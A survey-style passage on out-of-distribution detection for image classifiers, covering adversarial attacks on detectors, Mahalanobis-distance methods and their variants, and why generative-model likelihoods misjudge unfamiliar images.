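Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that outside inputs can be easier to detect when their unusual feature resembles what the network looks at. The theory and the near/far division both suggest instead that outside inputs are easier to detect the less they resemble normal ones. The researchers trained networks to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant using photographs without ink marks, then tested whether detectors flagged photographs with ink on the skin. Lesions are reddish, so red ink resembles them more than black ink does. A detector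 based on feature distances had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black.

The name refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often missed a person in a black gorilla suit. Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks of skin photographs, chest X-rays and factory parts. Most methods did significantly worse when the foreign object's colour differed from that of the region the classifier relies on. To rule out other differences between the photographs as the cause, they also recoloured the colour charts that appear in some skin images. The effect applies only to subtle objects, as charts covering more than a tenth of the image were easy to detect in any colour.

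Confidence scores lost less performance than feature-based scores. This is probably because colour varies a lot among normal images, and many feature-based detectors give less weight to directions with high variation, so an unusual colour adds little to their scores. Removing those directions from the features reduced the loss for several methods. The evidence from skin photographs is much stronger than that from the factory tests, some of which had fewer than 20 images with ink.

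### Attacks in both directions

An attacker can alter an out-of-distribution image so that the detector accepts it and the system acts on a meaningless label, or alter an in-distribution image so that the detector rejects it. Both attacks usually use projected gradient descent on the detector's score instead of the training loss.

If the detector accepts any image with an energy below −9, an attacker has to lower the house number's energy of −7.11 by 1.89. Changing all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 would leave the image still looking like a house number. These changes total about 96, so if the score were linear, an average slope of 0.02 per value would be enough.

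Stoica and colleagues ran 40-step versions of both attacks on CIFAR-10 detectors. The table gives the average AUROC over six outside datasets.

| Score | Normal images attacked, 2/255 | Outside images attacked, 2/255 | Normal images attacked, 8/255 | Outside images attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Energy | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| ODIN | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
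| PRO with fDBD | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| ROSS with top probability | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| ROSS with energy | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| ROSS with fDBD | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

At 8/255, the ordinary scores are far worse than guessing. An AUROC of 0.04 means that an attacked out-of-distribution image gets a more normal score than an in-distribution image 96% of the time. fDBD scores an image by its estimated distance from the class boundaries. PRO searches near each image for a change that lowers its score. This gives some protection against attacks that also lower scores, but much less against attacks that raise them.

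### Hardened detectors

ROSS, the detector that Stoica and colleagues propose, scores 25 noisy copies of each image and takes the median, a form of the smoothing behind certified classifiers. It also measures how much the 25 scores vary, because scores for outside images tend to be less stable. If the median m is above a threshold t that 95% of normal images exceed, the final score is

t + (m − t) × (1 + λ/s),

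where s is the typical deviation from the median and λ is 0.05. Otherwise the score is just m. With t = 0.7 and m = 0.9, an image with stable scores (s = 0.01) gets 1.9, and one with unstable scores (s = 0.1) gets 1.0.

More noise gives more protection but makes normal and out-of-distribution images harder to tell apart. With noise of standard deviation 0.025, one version of ROSS had an AUROC of 0.91 without an attack and 0.19 when the attacker altered out-of-distribution images by up to 8/255. With the recommended noise of 0.1, the figures were 0.85 and 0.54.

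Even these figures are probably too high, because the attacks in the main tests targeted the underlying score and not ROSS itself. Stoica and colleagues also tried attacking ROSS directly, averaging gradients over five randomly noised copies with a budget of 4/255. This left the AUROC about three points higher than the simpler attack on the underlying score did. They conclude that the simpler attack is the better test, but the result may only mean that the attack on ROSS needed more copies or better tuning, since an attacker who targets the whole detector should do at least as well as one who targets part of it.

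Adversarial training is the main alternative. Two earlier detectors, ATOM and ATD, train on attacked images and need a large set of outliers. In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) present SaGD, a detector that trains on attacked normal images without outliers. It scores an input by its distance from training images in latent space. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and a PGD attack at 8/255, they report an AUROC of 0.73 for ATOM, 0.80 for ATD and 0.95 for SaGD. Without an attack, SaGD scored 0.96.

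These numbers are not comparable with those for ROSS, and the attacks seem to have been weak. Li, Chang and Chen used standard attacks from a software toolbox and do not describe any that targeted the detector's own score. ODIN kept an AUROC of 0.55 at 8/255 in their test, but 0.25 or less in Stoica and colleagues' test, where the attacks targeted its score. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, SaGD did slightly better under the PGD attack (0.88) than without it (0.87), which suggests that the attack was not aimed at the detector. SaGD's robustness to an attacker who knows how it works is therefore still unknown.

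## The Mahalanobis detector and other distances in latent space

SaGD is one of many detectors that use the position of an image's features instead of its class scores. The best known is the Mahalanobis detector, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018 for both adversarial and out-of-distribution images. It needs no change to the classifier, and researchers still rely on it. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026), for example, uses it as the default measure of how far an input lies from the training data.

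### Distance in units of normal variation

To set up the detector, a developer runs the training images through the finished network and records their features in the last hidden layer. The average for each class c is the class mean μ_c. A single covariance matrix Σ, shared by all the classes, describes how much the features vary around their class means and which features vary together. A new image with features f then gets the score

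M = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c).

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. The detector rejects the image if M is above a threshold, usually set to accept 95% of normal images.

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each squared deviation by the variance in that direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 0.25, and the class mean is at (0, 0). The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are at the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but the first scores 2²/4 = 1 and the second 2²/0.25 = 16, because a deviation of 2 is one standard deviation for the first feature and four for the second. Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, describe the same calculation as whitening, or rescaling, the latent space so that normal images vary equally in every direction, and then measuring Euclidean distance.

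The method assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues justify this with a link to softmax. Multiplied out, the squared distance to class c is

fᵀΣ⁻¹f − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹f + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels from the class probabilities. The rest is linear in f, like the last layer of a classifier, so Gaussian clouds lead to a softmax classifier. But a softmax classifier can have features of any shape, so its features need not be Gaussian. Lee and colleagues also found that labelling images by their nearest class mean was about as accurate as using softmax. This supports the choice of class means, but we learn little from it about the edges of the clouds, where the detector's threshold lies.

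### Two additions and their tuning

The full detector adds two steps. It changes every pixel slightly to lower M, much as ODIN does to raise the top probability. It also fits class means and a covariance matrix to several layers of the network, then combines the layers' scores using weights from logistic regression, a simple model trained to tell normal inputs from bad ones. The table shows what each step contributed for a CIFAR-10 network, with images of house numbers as the outside data and a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images.

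| Detector | House numbers caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 32% | 0.90 |
| ODIN | 87% | 0.97 |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer only | 55% | 0.94 |
| Mahalanobis with the pixel step | 92% | 0.98 |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 91% | 0.98 |
| Mahalanobis with both | 96% | 0.99 |

On its own, the Mahalanobis distance did worse than ODIN. The detector beat ODIN only with the additions, which need tuning. The logistic regression must be trained on examples of bad inputs, which a real user may not have. *Igeood* (2022), a paper on a later detector, describes fitting the layer weights to a validation set that mixes normal and out-of-distribution images. According to *Why Should we Combine Training and Post-Training Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2019), the method needs samples from the same out-of-distribution data on which it will later be tested. Lee and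 colleagues report that they could also tune it using only training images without losing performance.

When tuned on adversarial images from the one-step fast gradient sign method, the Mahalanobis detector also caught images from three stronger attacks. It caught 95.8% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's attack on a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 82.9% for the best earlier detector. But these attacks targeted only the classifier, and Tramèr later judged the detector's results implausible.

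### What the logits cannot show

The term fᵀΣ⁻¹f measures how far the features are from the origin in units of normal variation. It cancels in softmax, so an image can be far from every class and still get ordinary probabilities. The Mahalanobis distance keeps this term, so it can detect such an image.

A network with 512 features and 10 classes computes its logits by multiplying the features by a 10 × 512 matrix. At most ten independent directions in latent space can affect the logits, so at least 502 leave them unchanged. If normal images have a standard deviation of 0.1 in one of those 502 directions, independently of the others, an image that deviates by 1 in that direction can have the same logits as a normal image but a squared Mahalanobis distance that is higher by 100. No score computed from the logits alone can distinguish the two images.

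This shows only that latent space can hold information that the logits lack. That information doesn't always distinguish out-of-distribution images from training images. In Li and colleagues' small network, for example, the features of out-of-distribution dogs overlapped with those of cats.

The directions in which normal images barely vary are also the hardest to measure. With a variance of one millionth, a deviation of 0.01 adds 100 to the score, so noise in such a direction can outweigh every other contribution. If the variance is exactly zero, Σ has no inverse. The usual substitute, the pseudo-inverse, gives that direction no weight, even though a direction with a tiny nonzero variance gets a very large one.

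Bolluyt and Comaniciu kept only enough of the highest-variance directions to account for 95% or 99% of the variance. They tested this on three versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, without retraining them for the new datasets. It raised the AUROC in 22 of 24 comparisons, so the low-variance directions added more noise than signal in these tests. With ImageNet as the normal data, the AUROC for far outside data rose from 0.77–0.86 to 0.82–0.91.

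ViM, a detector from 2022, finds the main directions in which the features of normal images vary, then measures the length of the part of a new image's features that lies outside those directions. It turns this length into the logit of an extra "outside" class and applies softmax to all the logits together. If a two-class network gives logits of 5 and 1, an extra logit of 4 gives the outside class a probability of 27%, and an extra logit of 7 gives it 88%.

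ViM does better than the plain Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet, so the leftover directions can be useful. The two findings may be compatible, because ViM measures the total length of the leftover part without dividing each direction by its own tiny variance. ViM's results also come from different networks, which were classifiers trained on the normal classes.

### Neighbours and local dimension

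A nearest-neighbour detector avoids the Gaussian assumption by measuring the distance from an image's features to those of the closest training images, so classes can have any shape. But it has to store the training features and search them for every new input.

Local intrinsic dimensionality, the earlier detector in Lee and colleagues' comparison, measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius takes in four times as many points on a flat sheet and eight times as many in a solid block, so the growth rate indicates the number of dimensions. In the original experiments, adversarial images tended to have neighbourhoods of higher dimension than normal ones, and the detector is a classifier trained on dimension estimates from several layers.

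Athalye and colleagues defeated this detector in their 2018 re-test. They attacked only the classifier, so it did not matter that the search for neighbours gives no useful gradient. Adversarial images that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence still got past the detector. The original tests had used images that only just crossed the class boundary, and the detector had learned to recognise those.

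### Feature length and spread across classes

In *Mahalanobis++* (2025), Müller and Hein traced many of the Mahalanobis detector's errors to the length of the feature vector. Out-of-distribution images often have short feature vectors, which can put them fairly close to all the class means. For example, if two classes have means of (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, a normal image at (5, 1) has a squared distance of 10 from the nearest mean. An out-of-distribution image at (0.5, 0.5) has a squared distance of 2.5, so it looks more normal.

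To fix this, they divide every feature vector by its own length before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. The normal image moves to (0.98, 0.20) and the outside one to (0.71, 0.71). If the new class means are close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), the squared Euclidean distances to the nearest mean are 0.04 and 0.59, so the outside image is now farther away, as it should be. Normalisation also brings the features closer to the Gaussian distribution that the method assumes.

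*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) also uses the distances to the other classes. In a four-class network, two images might each be at a distance of 3 from their nearest class, with the other three distances all 9 for one image and all 5 for the other. The Mahalanobis detector cannot separate them, but the variance of the four distances is 6.75 for the first image and 0.75 for the second. Normal images tend to resemble the first, with one class close and the rest far away, so MahaVar subtracts a small multiple of this variance from the nearest distance.

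The explanation comes from neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training. Images of the same class cluster tightly around their mean, and the class means become equally far apart. With C classes at a distance K from one another, an image exactly at its class mean has one squared distance of 0 and C − 1 of K², so the variance is (C − 1)K⁴/C². An image equally far from every class has a variance of zero. Equal spacing of 1,000 class means requires at least 999 features, but the vision transformer in Kim and Yoon's tests has only 768. On that network, the variance term raised the AUROC by just 0.003, compared with 0.012 on each of the other two.

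The table gives Kim and Yoon's results under OpenOOD's rules. The ImageNet figures are averages over three networks.

| Score | ImageNet AUROC | ImageNet miss rate | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.81 | 66% | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Energy | 0.74 | 70% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.83 | 63% | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| ViM | 0.86 | 55% | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.80 | 63% | 0.88 | 0.67 |
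| Mahalanobis++ | 0.88 | 47% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| MahaVar | 0.89 | 45% | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Without the 2018 additions, the Mahalanobis distance is no better a detector than the top probability on ImageNet and much worse on CIFAR-100. Most of the improvement comes from normalising the features. The variance term adds about one point, and its weight needs tuning on a few outside images. Detection gets worse if the weight is too high, and variance alone has an AUROC of only 0.60.

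Latent-space methods do not always perform best. On CIFAR-10, the energy score has a miss rate of 40%, lower than MahaVar's 46%. On ImageNet, two methods that rescale the network's activations before scoring the logits performed best on a convolutional network. On one of the transformers, however, their AUROCs fell to 0.64 and 0.23, while MahaVar stayed ahead of the other methods. A user may care more about good results across architectures than about one extra point on a single network.

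### Which layers to use

Lee and colleagues found that features from earlier layers often distinguished out-of-distribution and adversarial images from normal ones better than features from the last hidden layer did. In *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025), however, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues tested seven types of newer image model and found that the final layer was usually the best single choice. Any advantage of an earlier layer was small and depended on the architecture.

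Lee and colleagues fitted separate class means to each layer, whereas Meza De la Jara and colleagues passed each layer's features through the output stage trained for the final layer. An early layer may do badly in the second test only because the output stage was not trained on its features, so these results do not rule out early layers for distance-based detectors.

Combining layers helped in both studies. Meza De la Jara and colleagues got the largest gains from combining three to six layers, mainly in CLIP models, while transformers trained on labelled images barely improved. They chose the combination whose scores on normal images were the most concentrated, so they needed no outside images. For one CLIP model, with ImageNet as the normal data, this cut the average miss rate from 46% to 29%. For another, the average fell from 42% to 31%, but the miss rate on one set of scenes rose from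 37% to 46%.

### Images that nobody can recognise

An experiment from July 2026 shows what latent-space distances can detect and how easily an attacker can hide it. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, made large changes to images that kept the classifier's label, whereas the usual attack makes a small change that alters it. Each step lowers the classifier's error on the original label, and a projection then moves the image away from the original if the ℓ2 distance between them is below a set minimum. The results resemble the fooling images of 2014, except that each one starts from a real photograph.

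On CIFAR-10, the changes reached an ℓ2 length of about 16, or 32 times the usual budget. An 18-layer network still gave every image its original label with almost complete confidence. Five people who looked at a sample of the images recognised 85% of the unaltered ones but only 8% of those with the largest changes. They chose "cannot tell" for 83% of the images with the largest changes.

Borji set each detector to reject 5% of normal images. The top probability and the energy score flagged none of the altered images at any size of change, as expected, because the attack makes the network more confident. The Mahalanobis distance flagged 100% of them. It also flagged 98% of ordinary adversarial images and 70% of house numbers, compared with none and 53% for the top probability.

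He then gave the attacker knowledge of the detector. The attack now minimised

error on the original label + λ × Mahalanobis distance,

while still keeping the image far from the original. The table shows the results for changes with an ℓ2 length of about 12, at which people had recognised 9% of images.

| λ | Label kept | Flagged by Mahalanobis distance | Flagged by top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
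| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 9% |

The smallest penalty Borji tried cut detection from 100% to zero, while the attack succeeded at least as often and changed the image at least as much. A second detector fitted to different images failed in the same way, so the attacker did not need the detector's exact means and covariance. Adversarial training of the classifier made no difference at this penalty.

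Using more layers gave little extra protection. When the penalty covered only the last hidden layer, a detector on an earlier layer still caught 22% of the images. Adding that layer to the penalty reduced this to zero as well. Borji initially set the threshold for one variant, which had a separate covariance for each class, on the same images used to fit it, and this made the variant seem to resist every attack. On new images, it rejected 77% of normal inputs.

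A nearest-neighbour detector that compares only the direction of feature vectors caught none of the altered images, even before the attacker adapted. The altered images' feature vectors must have pointed in much the same direction as those of normal images. The Mahalanobis distance may have detected the altered images partly because their feature vectors had unusual lengths, and Mahalanobis++ removes differences in length. Borji did not test Mahalanobis++, so its better benchmark scores may not carry over to images like these.

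The experiment was small, with five people making 260 judgements in total and only 12 at the largest change. All the tests of adaptive attacks used CIFAR-10, although the contrast between detectors before adaptation also appeared on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. On a small vision transformer, the Mahalanobis distance caught at most half of the altered images even before adaptation. Still, the drop from 100% to zero is too large to be explained by sampling error, and it agrees with what Carlini and Wagner found in 2017 when they attacked a detector based on feature density.

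### Compressed photographs and filtered brain signals

Distances in latent space can also fail to detect attacks that were not designed to evade them. In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) made 1,002 fake faces and altered each pixel by up to 2/255 so that deepfake detectors would accept them as real. They then tried to recognise the altered images by their Mahalanobis distance in the features of two deepfake detectors.

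Detecting attacked images by their distance from the class means failed because of JPEG compression. Real photographs saved at moderate JPEG quality usually lay farther from the means than the attacked images did. The AUROC for telling attacked images from compressed ones was between 0.01 and 0.18, so the compressed photograph was the farther of the two in at least 82% of pairs. A threshold low enough to catch the attacks would have rejected almost every compressed photograph.

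Combining five layers, as Lee and colleagues had done, seemed to solve the problem. In a pilot with 100 images of each kind, it separated attacked images from all the others with an AUROC of 1.000. Kim and colleagues then refitted the means and covariances on a much larger collection, including 24,404 competition images, and the detector missed all 1,002 of their own attacked images. The average distance had risen from 224 to 1,514, so the decision rule learned in the pilot no longer worked. Five attempts to repair the detector recovered at most 4.4% of the missed images.

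They attribute this to broader variation in the larger collection. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a larger covariance alone makes Mahalanobis distances smaller. Whatever the cause, refitting changed the scale of the distances, and the rule depended on that scale. A perfect score on a few hundred images did not reveal this dependence.

The opposite error occurs with EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, trained networks on two clinical datasets and altered the test recordings in ways that equipment or software errors might. When a high-pass filter weakened the slow waves, the Mahalanobis distance did worse than guessing, because the filtered recordings scored as more normal than the originals. Its AUROC fell as the filter became stronger, from 0.35 to 0.29 on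 one dataset and from 0.26 to 0.15 on the other. Removing part of a signal probably weakens the features and pulls them towards the middle of the training data, the same problem that normalisation addresses in images.

The distance did better on other alterations. When Bomatter and Gouk shuffled all the recording channels, the distance had an AUROC of 0.78 on the first dataset, while none of the four output-based scores exceeded 0.53. The energy score did better on the strongest high-pass filter, with an AUROC of 0.68. A hospital that used only one of them would have missed a fault that the other could detect.

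### Latent space among the other defences

The main practical advantage of distance-based detectors, which confidence scores share, is that they work on a finished network. Distances also work when there are no class scores, for instance when a network predicts a number or a general model is applied to a new task. Bolluyt and Comaniciu applied CLIP models to images of tumour cells. The models labelled only 22% to 31% of the images correctly when matching them to written class names. Using class means and a covariance fitted to labelled examples raised this to 81% to 84%, and the same statistics also detected images from other sources.

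Like confidence scores and input detectors, these distances are weak against an informed attacker, and Tramèr's theorem also applies to them. Certified networks can limit how much the attacker changes the score. If the features can move no farther than the image does, as in a 1-Lipschitz network, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can change the unsquared Mahalanobis distance by at most ε/s, where s is the smallest standard deviation in the covariance. With ε = 0.5 and s = 0.1, the limit is 5.

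If the 512 features were Gaussian, 95% of normal images would lie within a distance of about 23.8 from their class mean. With that threshold, the detector would always reject an out-of-distribution image that started more than 28.8 from every class, whatever the attacker did within the budget. If s were 0.01, the required distance would rise to 73.8. Dividing by small variances makes the detector sensitive but also magnifies the attacker's influence, so dropping the low-variance directions would strengthen the guarantee. The guarantee would still do little against adversarial examples, because their original images start inside the threshold. None of the detectors in this section comes with such a guarantee.

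Like any detector, a distance can reject an input but cannot label it. Ziomek and colleagues instead blend the network's prediction with a fallback chosen in advance, such as the average of the network's predictions. The weight on the network falls towards zero as the Mahalanobis distance grows, and the method learns the rate of this decline from ordinary held-out data, without outside examples. This makes rejection gradual, but someone still has to choose a sensible fallback. An attacker who can lower the distance, as in Borji's test, would also keep the weight on the network high.

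## Image likelihoods as tests of familiarity and as classifiers

The Mahalanobis detector fits a simple probability distribution to a classifier's features and rejects inputs that are improbable under it. A density model fits a far more flexible distribution, usually to the pixels. It gives every possible image x a density p(x), and these densities add up to one over all images. Training raises the density of the training photographs, so the density elsewhere has to fall. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed rejecting inputs with low density. This seemed natural because a classifier has seen few examples in low-density regions, and the test needs no labels.

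In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that density models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher densities to SVHN house numbers than to CIFAR-10 test photographs. The test can therefore rate unfamiliar images as more familiar than images like those in the training set.

### House numbers against photographs

The team tried three kinds of model. PixelCNN predicts each colour value from the earlier ones and multiplies the probabilities to get the probability of the whole image. Glow, a normalizing flow, turns the image into Gaussian noise through reversible steps. The image's density is the density of that noise multiplied by how much the steps stretch the space around the image. A variational autoencoder compresses the image into a short code and rebuilds it, which gives an approximate density.

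The logarithm of the density is called the log-likelihood. Researchers usually report it as bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a more probable image. The table gives the results for Glow.

| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | A single flat colour | 0.59 |
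| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | Clothing | 2.96 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | Handwritten digits | 1.83 |

The gap of 1.07 bits per value between photographs and house numbers adds up to about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in an image, a factor of roughly 10⁹⁹⁴ in density.

The problem disappears when the datasets are swapped, as a Glow model trained on house numbers gives lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs. Models trained on celebrity faces and on ImageNet also gave house numbers likelihoods that were too high, and all three kinds of model made the error on CIFAR-10. Averaging five Glow models did not help, and neither would stopping the training early.

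In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) measured an AUROC of 0.083 for house numbers with Glow, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Rejecting images with high likelihoods instead would not solve this, because the same model correctly gave random noise a lower likelihood than any photograph, so the reversed rule would accept all of the noise.

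### Why simple images score high

Nalisnick and colleagues explained the result with an approximation. Suppose that two sets of images have the same average and that the log-likelihood curves downwards around it. Then, for a single pixel value,

average log p(outside) − average log p(normal) ≈ ½ × curvature × (outside variance − normal variance).

The curvature is negative, so the dataset with less variance gets the higher likelihood. House numbers have nearly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less, so they get the higher likelihood. This also explains why swapping the datasets removes the problem. The team checked the explanation by moving pixel values towards mid-grey, and the likelihood rose. The formula is crude, since it holds only near the average and the team worked it out fully only for a simplified version of Glow.

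Serrà and colleagues tested the broader idea that simple images get high likelihoods. They averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks until only one flat colour remained, and the likelihood rose at each stage. Across a dozen datasets, the likelihood under CIFAR-10 models fell as the size of the losslessly compressed image file grew, with a correlation stronger than −0.9. File size alone would have detected out-of-distribution images about as well as the trained model did.

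A smooth image is easy to predict, whatever it shows, because each pixel resembles its neighbours. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) found that flows learn such local correlations, which are not specific to the training images. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) found a similar effect in a model trained on bacterial DNA, whose likelihoods depended heavily on the share of G and C in a sequence. Those likelihoods separated known from unknown bacteria with an AUROC of only 0.63.

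### High density where samples almost never fall

Complexity describes which images score too high, but it doesn't explain why the model never generates house numbers despite assigning them such high likelihood.

One answer is that in high dimensions, the densest region can contain almost no samples. If a point's 3,072 coordinates are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, its squared distance from the centre is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1, so its distance is close to √3,072, or about 55.4. The standard deviation of this distance is only about 0.7, so nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 from the centre.

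The density at distance r from the centre is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so it is e¹⁵³⁶, or about 10⁶⁶⁷, times higher at the centre than where the samples are. But there is so little volume near the centre that fewer than one sample in a billion falls within a distance of 50 from it. If the centre represented a plain grey image, that image would have the highest density but would almost never be sampled.

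The region where samples do fall is called the typical set. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed rejecting images whose likelihood is unusual in either direction. For a batch of images, the score is

| average of −log p over the batch − average of −log p over the training images |.

With a threshold that wrongly rejected about 1% of normal batches, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, using a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The test is less useful for a single image, and it fails when the two datasets have similar likelihoods. For example, it flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 CIFAR-100 images, and it could not separate CIFAR-10 photographs from celebrity faces when the Glow model was trained on the faces.

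### An error in the model

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the typicality explanation. That explanation implies that house numbers have a high density under the true source of CIFAR-10 photographs but are rare. If so, even a perfect model could not always distinguish the two. They find it more plausible that this source would never produce a house number, in which case the true density is zero and the model is wrong to assign a high one.

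They also consider the choice of the typical set arbitrary. For example, if each entry in a long sequence is 1 with a probability of 75%, the most probable sequence is all ones, but it lies outside the typical set, whose members are about three quarters ones. Replacing one member with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size that is slightly more probable.

A tiny error in the model is enough to produce this result. Suppose the true source has a million equally likely images, and a model moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 outside images. Each outside image then has a probability of 0.01/10,000, or one in a million, while each normal image has 0.99 in a million. The outside images score higher, although the model generates one only 1% of the time. With 100 outside images, moving 0.01% of the probability has the same effect. This explains the result without appealing to typicality,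 provided there are far fewer possible outside images than normal ones. Smooth pictures are probably much rarer than textured ones among all possible combinations of pixels.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test whether the two sources never overlap, but the assumption is reasonable for house numbers and animals. Their explanation also fits the evidence on complexity, which shows where the error occurs. Density models trained explicitly to give outside images low density provide further support, because they kept high likelihoods on normal images. The networks can therefore represent a better solution, but ordinary training does not find it. The typicality test may still work for a different reason than its designers gave, because an image with a wrongly inflated likelihood is also far from the training average.

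### Likelihood ratios and complexity corrections

Ren and colleagues tried to cancel the part of the likelihood that has nothing to do with content. They trained a second, "background" model on images in which they had replaced some pixels at random, typically 10% to 20%. This destroys the objects but keeps the general statistics. The score is

log p(x) − log p₀(x),

where p₀ is the background model's density. With PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, this raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers from 0.095 to 0.931. The amount of noise needs tuning, and Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that methods trained on perturbed images fail on some outside datasets.

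Serrà and colleagues used an ordinary image compressor, which needs no training, as the second model. Their score is the model's bits per dimension minus the compressor's. Suppose a photograph takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and 5 under the compressor, while a house number takes 2.4 and 3. The scores are −1.5 and −0.6, so the house number now scores as less familiar than the photograph. With Glow, the AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.083 to 0.950. For CIFAR-100, whose images are about as complex as CIFAR-10's, it rose only from 0.58 to 0.74, and with PixelCNN++ it stayed close to chance, at 0.54.

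Other tests don't always reproduce the published scores for these repairs. WAIC, a 2018 method, lowers an image's score when several density models assign it different likelihoods. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) lists an AUROC of 1.000 for WAIC on house numbers, but in 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the method's reported performance, and a test from November 2026 gives 0.76.

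### Scores from diffusion models

That test comes from *DUO* by Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), who compared 13 detectors that use no labels on 12 pairs of datasets. The table gives some of the AUROCs, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data in the first two columns.

| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Average of 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality test | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| WAIC | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
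| Diffusion likelihood | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Diffusion likelihood, corrected for complexity | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Reconstruction error (DDPM-OOD) | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| EigenScore | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| DUO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Better generative models have not made plain likelihood a good test of whether an image is familiar. Diffusion models produce much better images than Glow, but their likelihoods are barely better than guessing at detecting out-of-distribution images.

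Reconstruction error works better. The detector adds noise to an image, removes it with the diffusion model, and measures how far the result is from the original. This can also fail when outside images are easier to denoise than normal ones. Suppose all training values are −1 or 1 and an outside value is 0. Heavy noise hides which training value an input started from, so the denoiser outputs roughly their average, 0. The error is then about 1 for normal inputs and almost 0 for the outside one.

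In this example, the denoiser's uncertainty is still greatest around the outside value. Javid and colleagues prove that a measure of this uncertainty can work where reconstruction fails. DUO measures a related signal in latent space. It nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions, records how strongly an inner layer responds, and combines the result with the reconstruction error. It chooses the layer and the weights using only normal images.

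DUO needs 197 runs of the network and 0.28 seconds per image, compared with 7,000 runs and 9.5 seconds for EigenScore, which estimates the uncertainty from the denoiser's output. DUO is not reliable on every dataset, and its AUROC is 0.54 when CIFAR-100 is the normal data and celebrity faces are the outside data. These benchmarks also involve no attacker.

Density can also be estimated in latent space instead of pixel space. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) trained a diffusion model on a classifier's features and reached an AUROC of 0.87 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and 0.73 with the two datasets swapped. They prove that density is the best possible score if out-of-distribution inputs are spread evenly over the space, but whether the spread is even depends on the coordinates. If a brightness value is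 equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, every value has the same density. If the values are squared, 0.01 has nine times the density of 0.81. Zhang and colleagues argue, however, that a change of coordinates cannot give density to an image whose true density was zero.

A more accurate density model does not always detect out-of-distribution inputs better. Li and colleagues deliberately worsened the covariance in a Gaussian model of ImageNet features. As they did, the likelihood of normal test images fell, but the detection of new classes steadily improved.

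### Classifying by likelihood

A density model can also choose a label. A generative classifier estimates p(x | y), the density of image x among images of class y, and picks the class that makes the image most probable. Bayes' rule justifies this when the classes are equally common:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) × p(y) / p(x).

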